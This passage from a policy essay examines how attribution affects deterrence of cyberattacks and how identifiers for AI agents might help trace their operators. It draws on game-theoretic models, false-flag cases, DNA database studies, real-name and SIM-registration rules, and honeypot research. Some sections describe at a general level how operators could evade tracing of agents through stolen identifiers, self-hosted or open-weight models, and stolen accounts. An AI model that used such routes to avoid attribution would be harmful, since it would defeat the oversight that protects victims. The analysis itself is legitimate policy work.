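where the sum runs over all the signals the defender might receive, the two π terms are the chances of a signal when this state attacks and when nobody does, and r is the chance that the defender retaliates against this state after that signal. Suppose a state would suffer retaliation 60% of the time after attacking, and 20% of the time when nobody had attacked. Attacking then adds only 40 points of risk, and the state attacks if its gain is more than 40% of what retaliation would cost it. Punishing states for attacks that never happened thus weakens deterrence.

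One of the three errors that Baliga and colleagues distinguish is the false alarm, in which the defender perceives an attack when there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. An earlier case is still in dispute. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* describes a worm that reached American war-planning material in 2008. Russian intelligence was the prime suspect, but some analysts thought the worm was so unsophisticated that it could have arrived without anyone intending harm.

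In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. European security researchers eventually found the worm.

Misidentifying an attacker can lead a state to bomb the wrong country. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, intruders stole data from American military networks through servers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The reverse happened in 2016, when a supposed lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 at first got the blame for breaking into the Democratic National Committee's servers. American authorities later concluded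 that Russian security agencies had invented him as cover.

### How one state's attacks embolden another

Suppose that state A attacks with probability 0.2 when it has an opportunity, and state B with probability 0.1. Both are equally likely to get an opportunity, and there are no false alarms. An attack occurs, and the signal contains no information about which state did it. The defender suspects B with probability 0.1 / (0.2 + 0.1), or one third. If A starts attacking with probability 0.4, the suspicion of B falls to 0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1), or one fifth, although B's behavior hasn't changed. A defender that sanctions every state it suspects with probability above one quarter would have punished B before the change but won't now, so B has less to fear and attacks more.

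Few governments would launch missiles when they are only 25% sure who attacked, but the same thing happens at higher standards when the evidence is better. If the evidence is six times as likely after an attack by B as after one by A, the defender is 75% sure of B's guilt when A attacks with probability 0.2, but only 60% sure when that probability rises to 0.4. A defender that wants to be 70% sure before retaliating would then stop retaliating against B.

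B's new freedom is limited, because its own attacks make it more suspect. With A at 0.4, B reaches the 70% standard again once it attacks with probability about 0.16, double the 0.08 that would have been enough when A was at 0.2. Suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others. Baliga and colleagues prove that, for this reason, their model always settles into a single pattern of attacks and retaliation. Models of crime waves, by contrast, can settle at either a low or a high level of crime, because every additional crime stretches the police further.

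A government therefore makes a mistake if it watches only its worst enemies. If it assumed that every attack came from the most aggressive state, a less aggressive one could attack without being punished. The 2018 US defence strategy concentrated on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues argue that this focus encourages other states to attack, and that those attacks make China and Russia less suspect.

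### When better evidence leads to more attacks

In the model, only some kinds of improvement in attribution strengthen deterrence, although officials often assume that all of them do. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| What changes for the defender | Effect on attacks | Equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| It catches attacks it used to miss and always names the right culprit | Fewer | Genuine records link an agent to the government that ran it |
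| It has fewer false alarms | Fewer | Agents that hired security testers use carry valid identifiers |
| It no longer notices attacks that it would have blamed on the wrong state | Fewer | Agents with stolen identifiers can no longer pass as somebody else's |
| It catches more attacks of every kind and identifies culprits as well as before | Fewer | Companies get better at noticing intruding agents |
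| It catches more attacks, but the new ones look like another state's work | Can rise | Monitoring finds more agents that carry stolen identifiers |
| It finds conclusive proof in a few cases where weaker evidence already led to retaliation | Can rise | Tracing succeeds only occasionally |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the fifth row with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. It misses a third of each country's attacks. Of those it notices, the Israeli attacks always look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks look Israeli and the rest look Saudi. Israel attacks at four in five of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. An attack that looks Israeli is then 76% likely to be Israeli, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates after both.

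Now Iran learns to notice every Israeli attack, but the newly noticed ones look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is therefore only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after those attacks. Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment and attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are then Saudi, and the chance that such an attack is Israeli falls to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those too, even though it notices more attacks than before, and Israel also begins to attack at every opportunity.

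The last row of the table can apply even with a single suspect. Suppose North Korea would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation, and the United States wants to be 50% sure before retaliating. Three quarters of North Korean attacks leave traces of North Korean servers, but so do a quarter of the periods without an attack. North Korea then attacks at 25% of its opportunities, and the US retaliates two thirds of the time when it sees the traces. Now suppose American analysts discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of attacks. If North Korea kept attacking at the old rate, server traces without the snippet would mean only a 40% chance that an attack had occurred. The US therefore retaliates less often after seeing them, and North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%.

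That result depends on the snippet being rare. If analysts found it in more than a third of attacks, certain retaliation in those cases alone would outweigh North Korea's gains. The danger is therefore greatest when a tracing method works just often enough to cast doubt on older evidence. The result also depends on the attackers knowing about the method, because better information can't harm a defender that keeps it secret.

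### Deciding on a response in advance

After an attack, a defender weighs only the costs and benefits of answering that attack, whereas beforehand it would also count the attacks that a firm threat could prevent. In the model, a defender that can commit itself in advance retaliates more often after at least some kinds of evidence, and every attacker attacks less. Governments can partly commit themselves by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, or by letting commanders respond without approval.

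Committing to retaliate more often after any evidence, weak or strong, works less well than committing to retaliate only after strong evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong. The best commitment is to retaliate three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, because once attacks become rarer, weak evidence is more likely to be a false alarm. Baliga and colleagues use this result to argue against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. Under that rule, the United Arab Emirates would have been held responsible for the teenagers' attacks in 1998. A rule that blamed a country for any agent running on its companies' models would have the same flaw.

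They also argue that a defender should direct its toughest promises of retaliation at the states it can influence most, which are not necessarily the most hostile. These are states whose attacks are easy to attribute, or that have more to lose from retaliation because their economies depend on vulnerable computer systems.

In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always reduces attacks, but adding a milder one can increase them, because an uncertain defender may use it where it would otherwise have used the severe one. Sanctions and exposure are mild compared with military force, so easy access to them could weaken deterrence, although they also allow a response where there would otherwise have been none. The model leaves out many of the dangers of severe weapons, including the possible consequences of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

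### Whom an attacker would imitate

A false flag is an attack that its author disguises as someone else's. In the model, an attacker that can imitate others prefers to imitate states that already attack often and are easy to detect, identify and copy. Evidence pointing to such a state seems believable, which draws suspicion away from the imitator.

Russia has hidden behind states that were already carrying out cyberattacks. American authorities say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency reports that Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues take these cases as signs that North Korean and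 Iranian aggression made Russia bolder, but the cases don't show that Russia would have attacked less without those countries to hide behind.

China's reputation may protect it in a similar way, because a state that others like to imitate can blame an imitator for its own attacks. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) describes Titan Rain, an intrusion of the early 2000s in which hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software. Experts suspected the Chinese government, but Chinese civilians or another country could have been responsible, and the United States did not retaliate. Baliga and colleagues think fear of false flags was a key reason for this restraint. In 2009, the investigators who uncovered GhostNet, a spying operation against governments and companies around the world, also traced it to China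 but allowed that another state might have run it from there.

### What agent identifiers would change

An agent identifier adds a new kind of evidence to the defender's signal, which reduces both detection failures and misidentification. If a valid identifier connects an agent in a power company's network to a foreign ministry, the victim may notice an attack it would have missed, and it will blame the right state.

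But saboteurs would send agents without identifiers, so the identifiers would probably help more by clearing innocent parties. The Michigan party's hackers might have caused no alarm if their tools had carried an identifier that the national committee could check. If legitimate testers routinely identify themselves, an agent without an identifier is stronger evidence of an attack, and the victim has less reason to hesitate.

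Stolen identifiers weaken deterrence. Suppose state A attacks with probability 0.2 and uses an identifier stolen from a company in state B in a quarter of its attacks. B attacks with probability 0.1 and carelessly leaves a genuine identifier of its own half the time. When the victim finds an identifier from B, there is only a 50% chance that B is guilty, because A's thefts produce this evidence as often as B's carelessness does. Without the thefts, the chance would be 100%. A victim that wants to be 75% sure of B's guilt will ignore B's identifiers even when they are genuine, so B can attack more freely. In this example, the victim would be better off if A's agents carried no identifier, which makes cancelling stolen identifiers as important as issuing valid ones.

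The canary method, in which a vendor searches its logs for signals planted where an agent would encounter them, could create the problem in the North Korean example. If these searches sometimes succeed, officials may take a failed search as evidence that the suspected state is innocent. But a government running a model on its own computers would leave no trace in a vendor's logs.

A successful trace leads to a person or a company, which investigators must still connect to a government. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how the security firm CrowdStrike did this. A researcher there followed the online name "cpyy" through registration data to a man called Chen Ping, then found photographs of military hats and office buildings in his online album. These led to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Other security firms are more sceptical of such research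 into individuals.

### Attribution as a political choice

An older line of argument holds that governments partly decide how much evidence they get, whereas the Baliga model takes the evidence as given. Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales* (2015), argues that a failure to deter attacks on minor targets is weak evidence about attacks on important ones, where victims are more willing to investigate and punish. An ambitious attacker also has to keep up a deception through a longer and more complicated operation, with more chances to make a mistake. Lindsay therefore expects deterrence to work best for the most important targets, with many anonymous attacks of low value and few of high value.

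Rid and Buchanan reach a similar conclusion by studying how investigators work, and summarise it as "attribution is what states make of it". When the damage is severe, a government spends more money and political capital on finding the culprit, and it also decides when the evidence is good enough to act on. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American military and research networks discovered in 1998. The Defense Department supplemented the digital evidence with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, which analysts checked for newly installed communications equipment. The combined evidence, which few private companies could have gathered, pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

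If governments have some choice about whom to blame, they can choose wrongly. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack on the state oil company to Shia activists inside the country. Prejudice might lead the investigators to assume that Iran ordered the attack, even if the evidence did not show it. Baliga and colleagues think that Rid and Buchanan concentrate on the technical evidence and neglect how a defender's expectations about each suspect affect whom it blames. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since high stakes can produce better evidence but the defender still interprets it in light of its suspicions.

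### One catastrophic attack carried out by software

Rid and Buchanan say that good attribution depends on resources, time and the attacker's sophistication. Resources would hardly be a problem after a national blackout that killed thousands of people, which is the strongest reason to expect their argument and Lindsay's to hold.

Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation. A threat can deter even if the punishment comes a year later, but leaders facing a frightened public may not feel able to wait. Sakellariadis argues in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* that deterrence requires further analysis after the attacker is identified, and that the time and knowledge this takes discourage states from relying on punishment. AI agents would add to that analysis, since a government might admit to owning an agent but claim that the agent acted on its own.

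An agent would also leave fewer human clues. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they pointed out that the officers' servers went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. The security firm Kaspersky inferred from slang in a spying program called Careto that its authors spoke Spanish. An agent can work at any hour, and its operator could tell it to write in any language. Investigators would lose less than it seems, because people can already fake working hours and slang quite easily. Intelligence about the officials who ordered an attack is harder to fake. Those officials would still have to discuss the plan and arrange for the computers, but with fewer people involved, spies would have fewer conversations to intercept.

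Investigators of a single attack also have no earlier attacks to compare it with. Groups that attack repeatedly tend to reuse servers and code, which is how analysts recognise them. The difficulty of an attack as elaborate as Stuxnet is itself a clue. Its developers needed detailed knowledge of Iran's centrifuges and somewhere to test the worm, and Rid and Buchanan conclude that few governments could have managed it. If AI agents let more states and groups mount such attacks, that clue becomes much less useful. Suppose all the suspects seem equally likely at first, and the evidence is ten times as likely if the real culprit did it as if any other suspect did. The victim can then be 83% sure of the culprit if there are three suspects, but only 34% sure if there are twenty.

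Severe punishment can deter a government even when it is unlikely. If retaliation would harm a government twenty times as much as it hopes to benefit from an attack, a 6% additional chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A government that values its own survival might therefore refrain even if it expected to remain anonymous most of the time. But it has to believe that the victim would act on the evidence it found. If the victim insists on being 75% sure and the investigation never gets beyond 34%, the culprit goes unpunished. So deterrence depends on how likely an investigation is to reach the victim's standard eventually. A government cannot be confident that it never will, because a defector or an intercepted message may turn up years later.

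A catastrophe may also lead the victim to accept weaker evidence. In the model, stronger pressure to punish somebody raises *y* and lowers the required certainty. That frightens potential attackers, but it also makes it easier for a third party to direct the retaliation at an innocent state. The model doesn't include attackers that would exploit quick retaliation on thin evidence, because its attackers gain nothing when the defender punishes someone else. Baliga describes such an attacker in Kellogg Insight, observing that anyone hoping to start a war between the United States and China has "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it".

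Governments usually attack to get something, and one that wants concessions has to make its demands known, from which the victim can infer a good deal about who is responsible. Lasting anonymity would therefore be useful in fewer cases, such as when a state wants to weaken a rival before a war or hopes that two of its rivals will fight each other.

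## Crime after offenders became easier to identify

States attack one another too rarely and too secretly for researchers to measure how the risk of being traced changes their behaviour. Ordinary crime is common enough to count, and several governments began making offenders easier to identify on known dates, so researchers can compare crime before and after.

The best evidence comes from DNA databases. A laboratory makes a profile from blood or skin cells that police find at a crime scene, and a computer compares it with the profiles of people police have already sampled. A match can give investigators a name when they had no suspect. Being in the database doesn't change the sentence for a crime, so if people offend less after police sample them, it is probably because they expect to be caught.

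### Denmark's expansion of its DNA register

Denmark opened its DNA register in July 2000. At first, police could add only suspects in the gravest crimes, such as murder, rape and robbery, and only when the profile was essential to a particular investigation. In May 2005, a new law let them sample anyone charged with an offence that carried a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, which added burglary and simple assault. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, used this change as a natural experiment. Police registered 4% of the men they charged in May 2005 and almost 40% of those they charged in October. The increase took a few months because of officers' summer holidays.

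Anker and colleagues compared men by the date they were charged. Comparing registered men with unregistered men would have been misleading, because police had more reason to register the worse offenders. Men charged in the spring of 2005 were much like men charged that October, but the October group was far more likely to end up in the database. The reform raised the share registered by about 35 percentage points. If reconviction fell by about 2.3 points across all the men charged after the reform, the effect on the 35 in every 100 who were registered because of it was about 6.5 points (2.3 ÷ 0.35).

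The data covered 66,911 charges against 38,674 men aged 18 to 30, over two years on either side of the summer of 2005.

| Time since the charge | Men convicted again, before the reform | Fall for men registered because of it | Relative fall | Relative fall in number of convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15.3% | 6.5 points | 42% | 49% |
| 2 years | 29.8% | 7.5 points | 25% | 36% |
| 3 years | 37.5% | 4.7 points | 13% | 20% |

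The 42% figure is therefore a first-year effect. By the third year, the fall in the share of men convicted again was only marginally significant. Some of the fading may be artificial, because unregistered men who reoffended were often registered as a result, which made the two groups more alike. The fading could also mean that registration delayed some crimes instead of preventing them.

Several checks support the main result. When the researchers pretended the reform had happened in other years, they found no effect. The men's ages, records and incomes gave no reason to expect a sudden drop in reoffending in 2005. Crimes reported to the police also fell by about 5% after the reform, and burglaries by 5 to 10%. Those reports come mostly from victims, so they don't depend on whether police caught anyone.

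### How the researchers separated deterrence from detection

Convictions are an imperfect measure of deterrence because they depend on both how often people commit crimes and how often police catch them. Registration should make people less likely to offend but more likely to be caught if they do, so the two effects partly cancel out in the data.

Anker and colleagues separated deterrence from detection by using the time a laboratory needs to return a DNA result. Police could expect to wait up to four weeks, so a database match could hardly have helped them charge somebody within three weeks of a crime. Any fall in these quickly solved crimes must come from deterrence. In the first year, the share of men convicted of such crimes fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 43%. Convictions for crimes that took longer to solve did not change significantly, as one would expect if the men committed fewer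 crimes but police solved more of them.

Convictions undercount crimes, because Danish police solved about 40% of reported crimes, leaving out offences such as bicycle theft that they hardly ever solve. Allowing for unsolved crimes, registration prevented about 0.52 crimes per man over three years, a 32% fall from 1.63 before the reform. It also led police to solve an extra 0.077 crimes per man, or 4.7% of the original 1.63. Adding 4.7 percentage points to a 40% rate raises the chance of being caught by about 12%. A 1% increase in the chance of being caught therefore reduced crime by about 2.7% (32 divided by 12). The 1% is proportional, meaning a rise from 40% to 40.4%.

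This estimate of 2.7 is imprecise. The method assumes that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. If the two effects differed by 20%, the estimate would be 2.4 or 2.9, depending on which was larger. The choice of denominator matters more. The extra solved crimes are among those that registered men still committed, about 1.11 each, and dividing by that smaller number gives an elasticity nearer 1.8. The estimate also cannot hold for large changes, since an elasticity of 2.7 implies that a 37% rise in detection would eliminate crime.

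Offenders also respond to perceived risk. Undark's *Do DNA Databases Make Would-Be Criminals Think Twice?* reports Doleac's view that a man who has just had his mouth swabbed thinks of television crime dramas and overestimates what the database can do. If she is right, the men were reacting to a perceived increase in risk much larger than the real 12%.

Even so, the Danish result partly addresses Nagin's doubt about whether better investigation deters anyone. Better investigation raised the risk of being caught, and the men who faced that higher risk committed fewer crimes.

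### The American studies

American states expanded their DNA databases at different times. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on Crime*, Doleac (2016) compared men released from prison in seven states in the year before an expansion with men released in the year after. The second group was far more likely to have to give a sample. For men who had served time for serious violent crimes, the requirement cut the chance of a new conviction within five years by 4.5 percentage points, or 17%. For serious property offenders, it cut the chance by 2.4 points, or 6%, but this effect shrank to 3% and lost statistical significance once she controlled for the month of release.

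These effects look much smaller than the Danish ones, partly because they were measured over different periods. Three years after release, the American violent offenders were 16% less likely to have a new conviction, compared with 13% in Denmark after the same period. Doleac also couldn't separate deterrence from detection, so her figures probably understate deterrence. She knew which men had to give a sample but not which men did, and some states were slow to analyse the samples they had.

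The American result is also less stable. Doleac (2012), an earlier draft of the same paper, reported that men convicted of aggravated assault were 23.4% more likely to be convicted again within three years if their state had profiled them. She concluded that the database was catching more of them than it deterred. The 2016 version combined several kinds of violent offender, followed them for five years, and found a decrease instead. Both results could be true of the groups they describe, but the finding depends so much on which offenders and years are chosen that it deserves less weight than the Danish one.

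Both versions also compared whole states and found that crime fell as databases grew. This comparison counts both solved and unsolved crimes. The 2016 estimate was that growth in the average state's database between 2000 and 2010 cut violent crime by 7% to 45%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Doleac estimated that preventing one serious crime by expanding databases costs under $600, compared with at least $26,300 by hiring more police.

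Other researchers have been less impressed. Doleac describes a study of Florida by Bhati, which found that profiling reduced reoffending by only 2 to 3% for robbery and burglary and increased it for other crimes. She objects that the study dated deterrence from the day the profile entered the database, although an offender would feel the threat from the day of the swab. The law professor Carole McCartney, whom Undark also quotes, points out that while Britain's database was expanding quickly, the number of crimes solved with it fell in 2004/05 and did not rise significantly over the next three years. This is a reasonable complaint about the database as a tool for detectives, but it is weaker evidence about deterrence, because deterring people also reduces the number of crimes to solve.

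In Orange County, California, defendants who gave DNA to the prosecutors' own database reoffended less than similar defendants who did not. But giving a sample was voluntary and often part of a plea deal, so those who agreed may have been less likely to reoffend anyway.

Public registers have had worse results. American states publish the names of convicted sex offenders, and Doleac cites several studies in which this did not reduce reoffending by the people listed. Research by Prescott and Rockoff, which she describes in the 2012 draft, found that the lists deterred people who weren't on them but increased reoffending by those who were. She suspects that public shame makes it hard to return to ordinary life. The Danish register was confidential, and the younger men on it also spent more time in education, while the older ones spent about four more months in work over four years. If the same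 is true of AI agents, a vendor that gives an operator's name only to the police will probably do better than one that publishes it, since an operator who has been publicly exposed has less reputation left to lose.

### Which offenders the DNA studies cover

Everyone in the Danish study had already been charged with a crime, and more than half of the charges were for property crime. Registration had its largest relative effect on men facing their first charge, whose reconviction rate in the first year fell by 71%, compared with 30% for men with earlier charges. The effect was also strong for fathers, and much weaker for men aged 24 to 30 than for men aged 18 to 23. Anker and colleagues warn that the results "cannot be generalized to the full population", because they describe the roughly 35% of charged men whom the reform brought into the register.

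These offenders had ordinary motives, expected to be alive and at home a year later, and had reason to fear prison. The extortionist from the earlier examples, who lives within reach of the police and wants a ransom, is similar enough for the comparison to be useful. He is probably older and more careful than a Danish burglar, but he also has more to lose.

None of this evidence applies to a person who wants to kill thousands of people for a cause. Such attacks are too rare to appear in the Danish data, and the method measures *re*offending, which has little relevance to someone who plans a single attack and may not survive it. Doleac's comparison of states includes murder, which fell as databases grew. But most American murders have one victim and grow out of quarrels, robberies or feuds, so that fall is almost no evidence that databases deter massacres.

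### South Korea's real-name rule

Whereas DNA databases hold the profiles of people whom police already suspect, South Korea tried to identify nearly everyone who commented online. It required websites to check each commenter's identity, including the national registration number that every resident has. The rule first applied to political websites, according to Poynter (2012), citing TechCrunch. In 2007 the government extended it to all sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and later to those with more than 100,000. A vendor that verified its customers' identities before letting them run an agent would be doing much the same.

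The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9% after the rule. The regulator counted comments before and after, with no comparison group, so we can't tell what would have happened without the rule. Still, such a small drop is hard to reconcile with a large effect.

Results on other measures are more mixed. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet in Korea* found that the number of comments on Daum, one of the largest Korean web portals, fell clearly in the short term. On another discussion site, dcinside, insults became rarer in replies but not in the posts that started a discussion. The drop was mostly in retorts to somebody else's abuse, and unprovoked insults in replies were as common as before. The real-name rule seems to have restrained people who lost their tempers more than people who set out to be abusive.

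*The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors* (2022) found that commenting fell after Naver, South Korea's leading portal, adopted a milder policy of showing each user's past comments without revealing who the user was. Fewer comments do not necessarily mean less abuse, and a policy that discourages everyone equally also silences much harmless speech. But the study suggests that a persistent record can influence people even when it contains no legal name, and some proposed agent identifiers would create such a record.

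The real-name rule may have done so little for two reasons. First, abusive commenters could move to foreign sites, which were exempt, and Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that they did. Second, police have little reason to pursue most insults, so a verified name rarely led to a penalty. Of the four links between an attack and a punishment, the rule strengthened the identity link but left the punishment link as weak as before. After a blackout, by contrast, police would certainly use the name.

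Hackers attacked Korean sites, presumably for the identity records that the rule required them to keep. Chan and colleagues foresee the same danger for agents. South Korea dropped the general rule because it restricted free speech. In January 2021, its Constitutional Court struck down a separate rule for election campaigns because it violated the rights to speak anonymously and to control one's personal data.

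### Compulsory registration of mobile phones

Mexico's regulator says that 166 countries require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to prove who they are. Kidnappers, extortionists and terrorists have used anonymous phones, so this requirement is the closest existing parallel to a rule that every AI agent must have a named operator.

The effect of mandatory SIM registration on crime is largely unknown. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) states that there had been "no empirical evidence" that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents mobile operators, who have to pay for the checks and don't want to, so its claim alone shouldn't settle the question. But supporters of registration could refute the claim with one good study, and none seems to have appeared for either extortion or terrorism.

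Evidence is lacking partly because such a study would be hard to do. In Denmark, similar men were registered or not depending on when they were charged, so the two groups could be compared. A national phone registration rule applies to everyone by the same deadline, which leaves no comparison group within the country. Governments also tend to adopt these rules when crime is already rising or after an attack, so a comparison between countries could make registration look useless or harmful when it had helped a little. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that registration has no effect.

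Mexico has tried three times to register mobile phone owners. The first register was meant to reduce crimes such as telephone extortion, including calls that falsely claim the caller has kidnapped a relative. By the 2010 deadline it held about 58 million phones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Some Mexico's cell phone owners get a service reprieve*. Owners could register by texting their personal details, which did not prove that the sender was the person named. Mexico abandoned this register and in April 2021 enacted a second, which required fingerprints or facial data as well as identity papers, as Global Voices' *Mexican registry for cell phone users sparks privacy concerns* (2021) describes. It abandoned that register too.

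Mexico's third attempt to register mobile lines began in January 2026. Phone companies must link every line to a customer and suspend unregistered lines, except for emergency calls, according to Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico*. The companies keep the data and the government has promised not to build a central register, so a single theft would expose less. Mexico News Daily reports that the government had to extend its deadline because millions of lines were still unregistered. It is too early to measure any effect on extortion.

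Extortionists can get around all three versions of the rule by stealing a phone, paying a poor person to register one, or calling from a foreign number. A good study would have to find out whether they do so often enough to defeat the rule.

### Known offenders and whole populations

Registering known offenders concentrates effort on the people most likely to offend again. In Denmark, police prevented one man from being convicted again in the first year for about every 15 they registered. By contrast, if one in a million customers of AI vendors would attempt a serious attack, and identity checks deterred a generous 42% of them, vendors would have to check about 2.4 million people to deter one attempt. Most of the burden would fall on people who would never attack anyone, but the checks may still be worthwhile because a single attack could be catastrophic and vendors have other reasons to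 check customers, such as preventing fraud.

A DNA database is also harder to evade than a register of phone numbers or vendor accounts, which are much easier to separate from their owners. Anker and colleagues point out that people shed skin cells constantly, so removing every trace would take planning and bleach, and matches in the Danish database kept rising after the reform. Being registered is also less memorable when it happens to everyone. A man whose mouth is swabbed by a police officer learns that the state will recognise him next time, whereas a customer who uploads a passport to open an account may have forgotten it within a week.

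Chan and colleagues discuss an agent-identification rule under which vendors verify every customer. Such a rule mostly resembles phone registration. It identifies accounts rather than bodies, and an operator can avoid it by stealing an account or running an open-weight model, much as Korean commenters moved to foreign sites. The best evidence for deterrence comes from registers of bodily identifiers, which the rule resembles less.

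Checking everyone has one advantage over an offender database, because it can identify people on their first offence. DNA from a crime scene cannot identify a culprit whom police have never sampled, but a verified account can be traced to a name even if its owner has no criminal record. This matters for catastrophic misuse because an attacker who succeeds the first time may have no earlier offence.

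Vendors could also build something closer to the Danish register by keeping a confidential list of people they had suspended for attempted attacks and telling those people that they would be recognised if they returned. This could deter someone who had been caught once, provided that vendors shared the list so that he could not open an account with a competitor.

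## Warnings, arrests and shutdowns aimed at computer attackers

Universities and police forces have already tried to deter computer attackers with messages similar to one a vendor might send, telling suspended customers it would recognise them. Some trials used honeypots, computers that look like ordinary targets but exist only to attract intruders and record what they do.

### Warning banners on decoy computers

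Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, ran two experiments with honeypots. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's website for rating crime-prevention programmes, describes the set-up at a large American university. Each machine rejected every password until an intruder had made a set number of guesses, then let the intruder in. Some machines, chosen at random, displayed a banner warning that unauthorised use could bring criminal penalties and that the university might give evidence to the police, while the others displayed no banner. Intruders could log in and out for 30 days.

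The first experiment recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 machines, and the second recorded 3,768 intrusions on 502 machines. In both, the banner shortened intrusions but did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, in which offenders carry on but change their behaviour to lower the risk of being caught.

Two later trials found weaker effects. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) tested a shorter message saying that the system was under continuous surveillance. Across 660 machines and 2,942 intrusions, the banner had no overall effect on whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit. It made them less likely to type commands only when that visit was long, and an effect that appears in one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. In a 2017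 trial by Testa and colleagues, a banner did not stop intruders from exploring the machine or changing its file permissions. That trial used 502 machines, as did Maimon's second experiment, so the two may share data.

CrimeSolutions rates the banners "Ineffective", although it acknowledges that they shortened intruders' visits slightly. It disagrees with Maimon and colleagues mostly about what a banner is for. The banners failed if the aim is to keep intruders out. Shorter visits might still hinder a saboteur who needs weeks inside an electricity company's network, but Testa's result suggests that intruders did not do less while they were there.

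The trials may also be poor evidence of how people respond to warnings. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, point out that critics have faulted such experiments for failing to distinguish humans from bots. In Testa's trial an intruder had to guess 150 to 200 passwords before getting in, so most intruders probably used a program, and a program that doesn't read the banner can't be frightened by it. By contrast, Moneva and Leukfeldt describe another experiment in which some warnings halved visits to a barely legal pornography site, where the visitors were presumably human. The university's threat was also rather empty, because an intruder who ignored it kept access for the full 30 days.

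### Attacks for hire

Better evidence comes from booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer or internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need no technical skill. Most want to knock an opponent out of an online game, though some extort money or disrupt school exams.

Many booters use reflected attacks. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the return address, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Researchers can set up honeypots that imitate these servers. When a booter tries to use one, the honeypot records the victim's address without adding to the attack traffic.

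*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of honeypot records, starting in 2014, and the running totals of attacks that booters publish to impress customers. Neither source is complete. In a comparison with the log of one booter, Webstresser, the honeypots had recorded 97% of the attacks that used three common methods, but only about a third of all the attacks that were probably reflected. Booters could have invented their totals, but the statistical patterns looked genuine, and the attacks they reported fell at the same times as the honeypot counts.

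The researchers then fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary a lot, to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, the model is

expected attacks = exp(10.289 + 0.010 × weeks + month effect + event effect)

The second term means attacks grew by about 1% a week. The month effects account for seasonal changes such as school holidays. An event effect measures how far attacks fell below the number expected from the trend and the season. For an FBI operation in December 2018 it was −0.393, and exp(−0.393) is about 0.675, so attacks were 32% below the expected number.

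| Event | What happened | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, October 2016 | A large hacking forum closed its booter marketplace | 30% | 13 weeks |
| vDOS, December 2017 | A British court gave a teenager a suspended sentence for offences linked to a booter | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Police seized a leading booter and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
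| Mirai, October 2018 | An American court sentenced one of the men behind a network of hijacked devices | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers first looked for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matched them to events in the news. Because there were about a dozen police and court actions in under three years, some matches could be coincidences. The differences between countries make the Webstresser result more convincing. After those arrests, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia, where suspects have less reason to fear extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably because booter customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation.

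### Arrests and sentences

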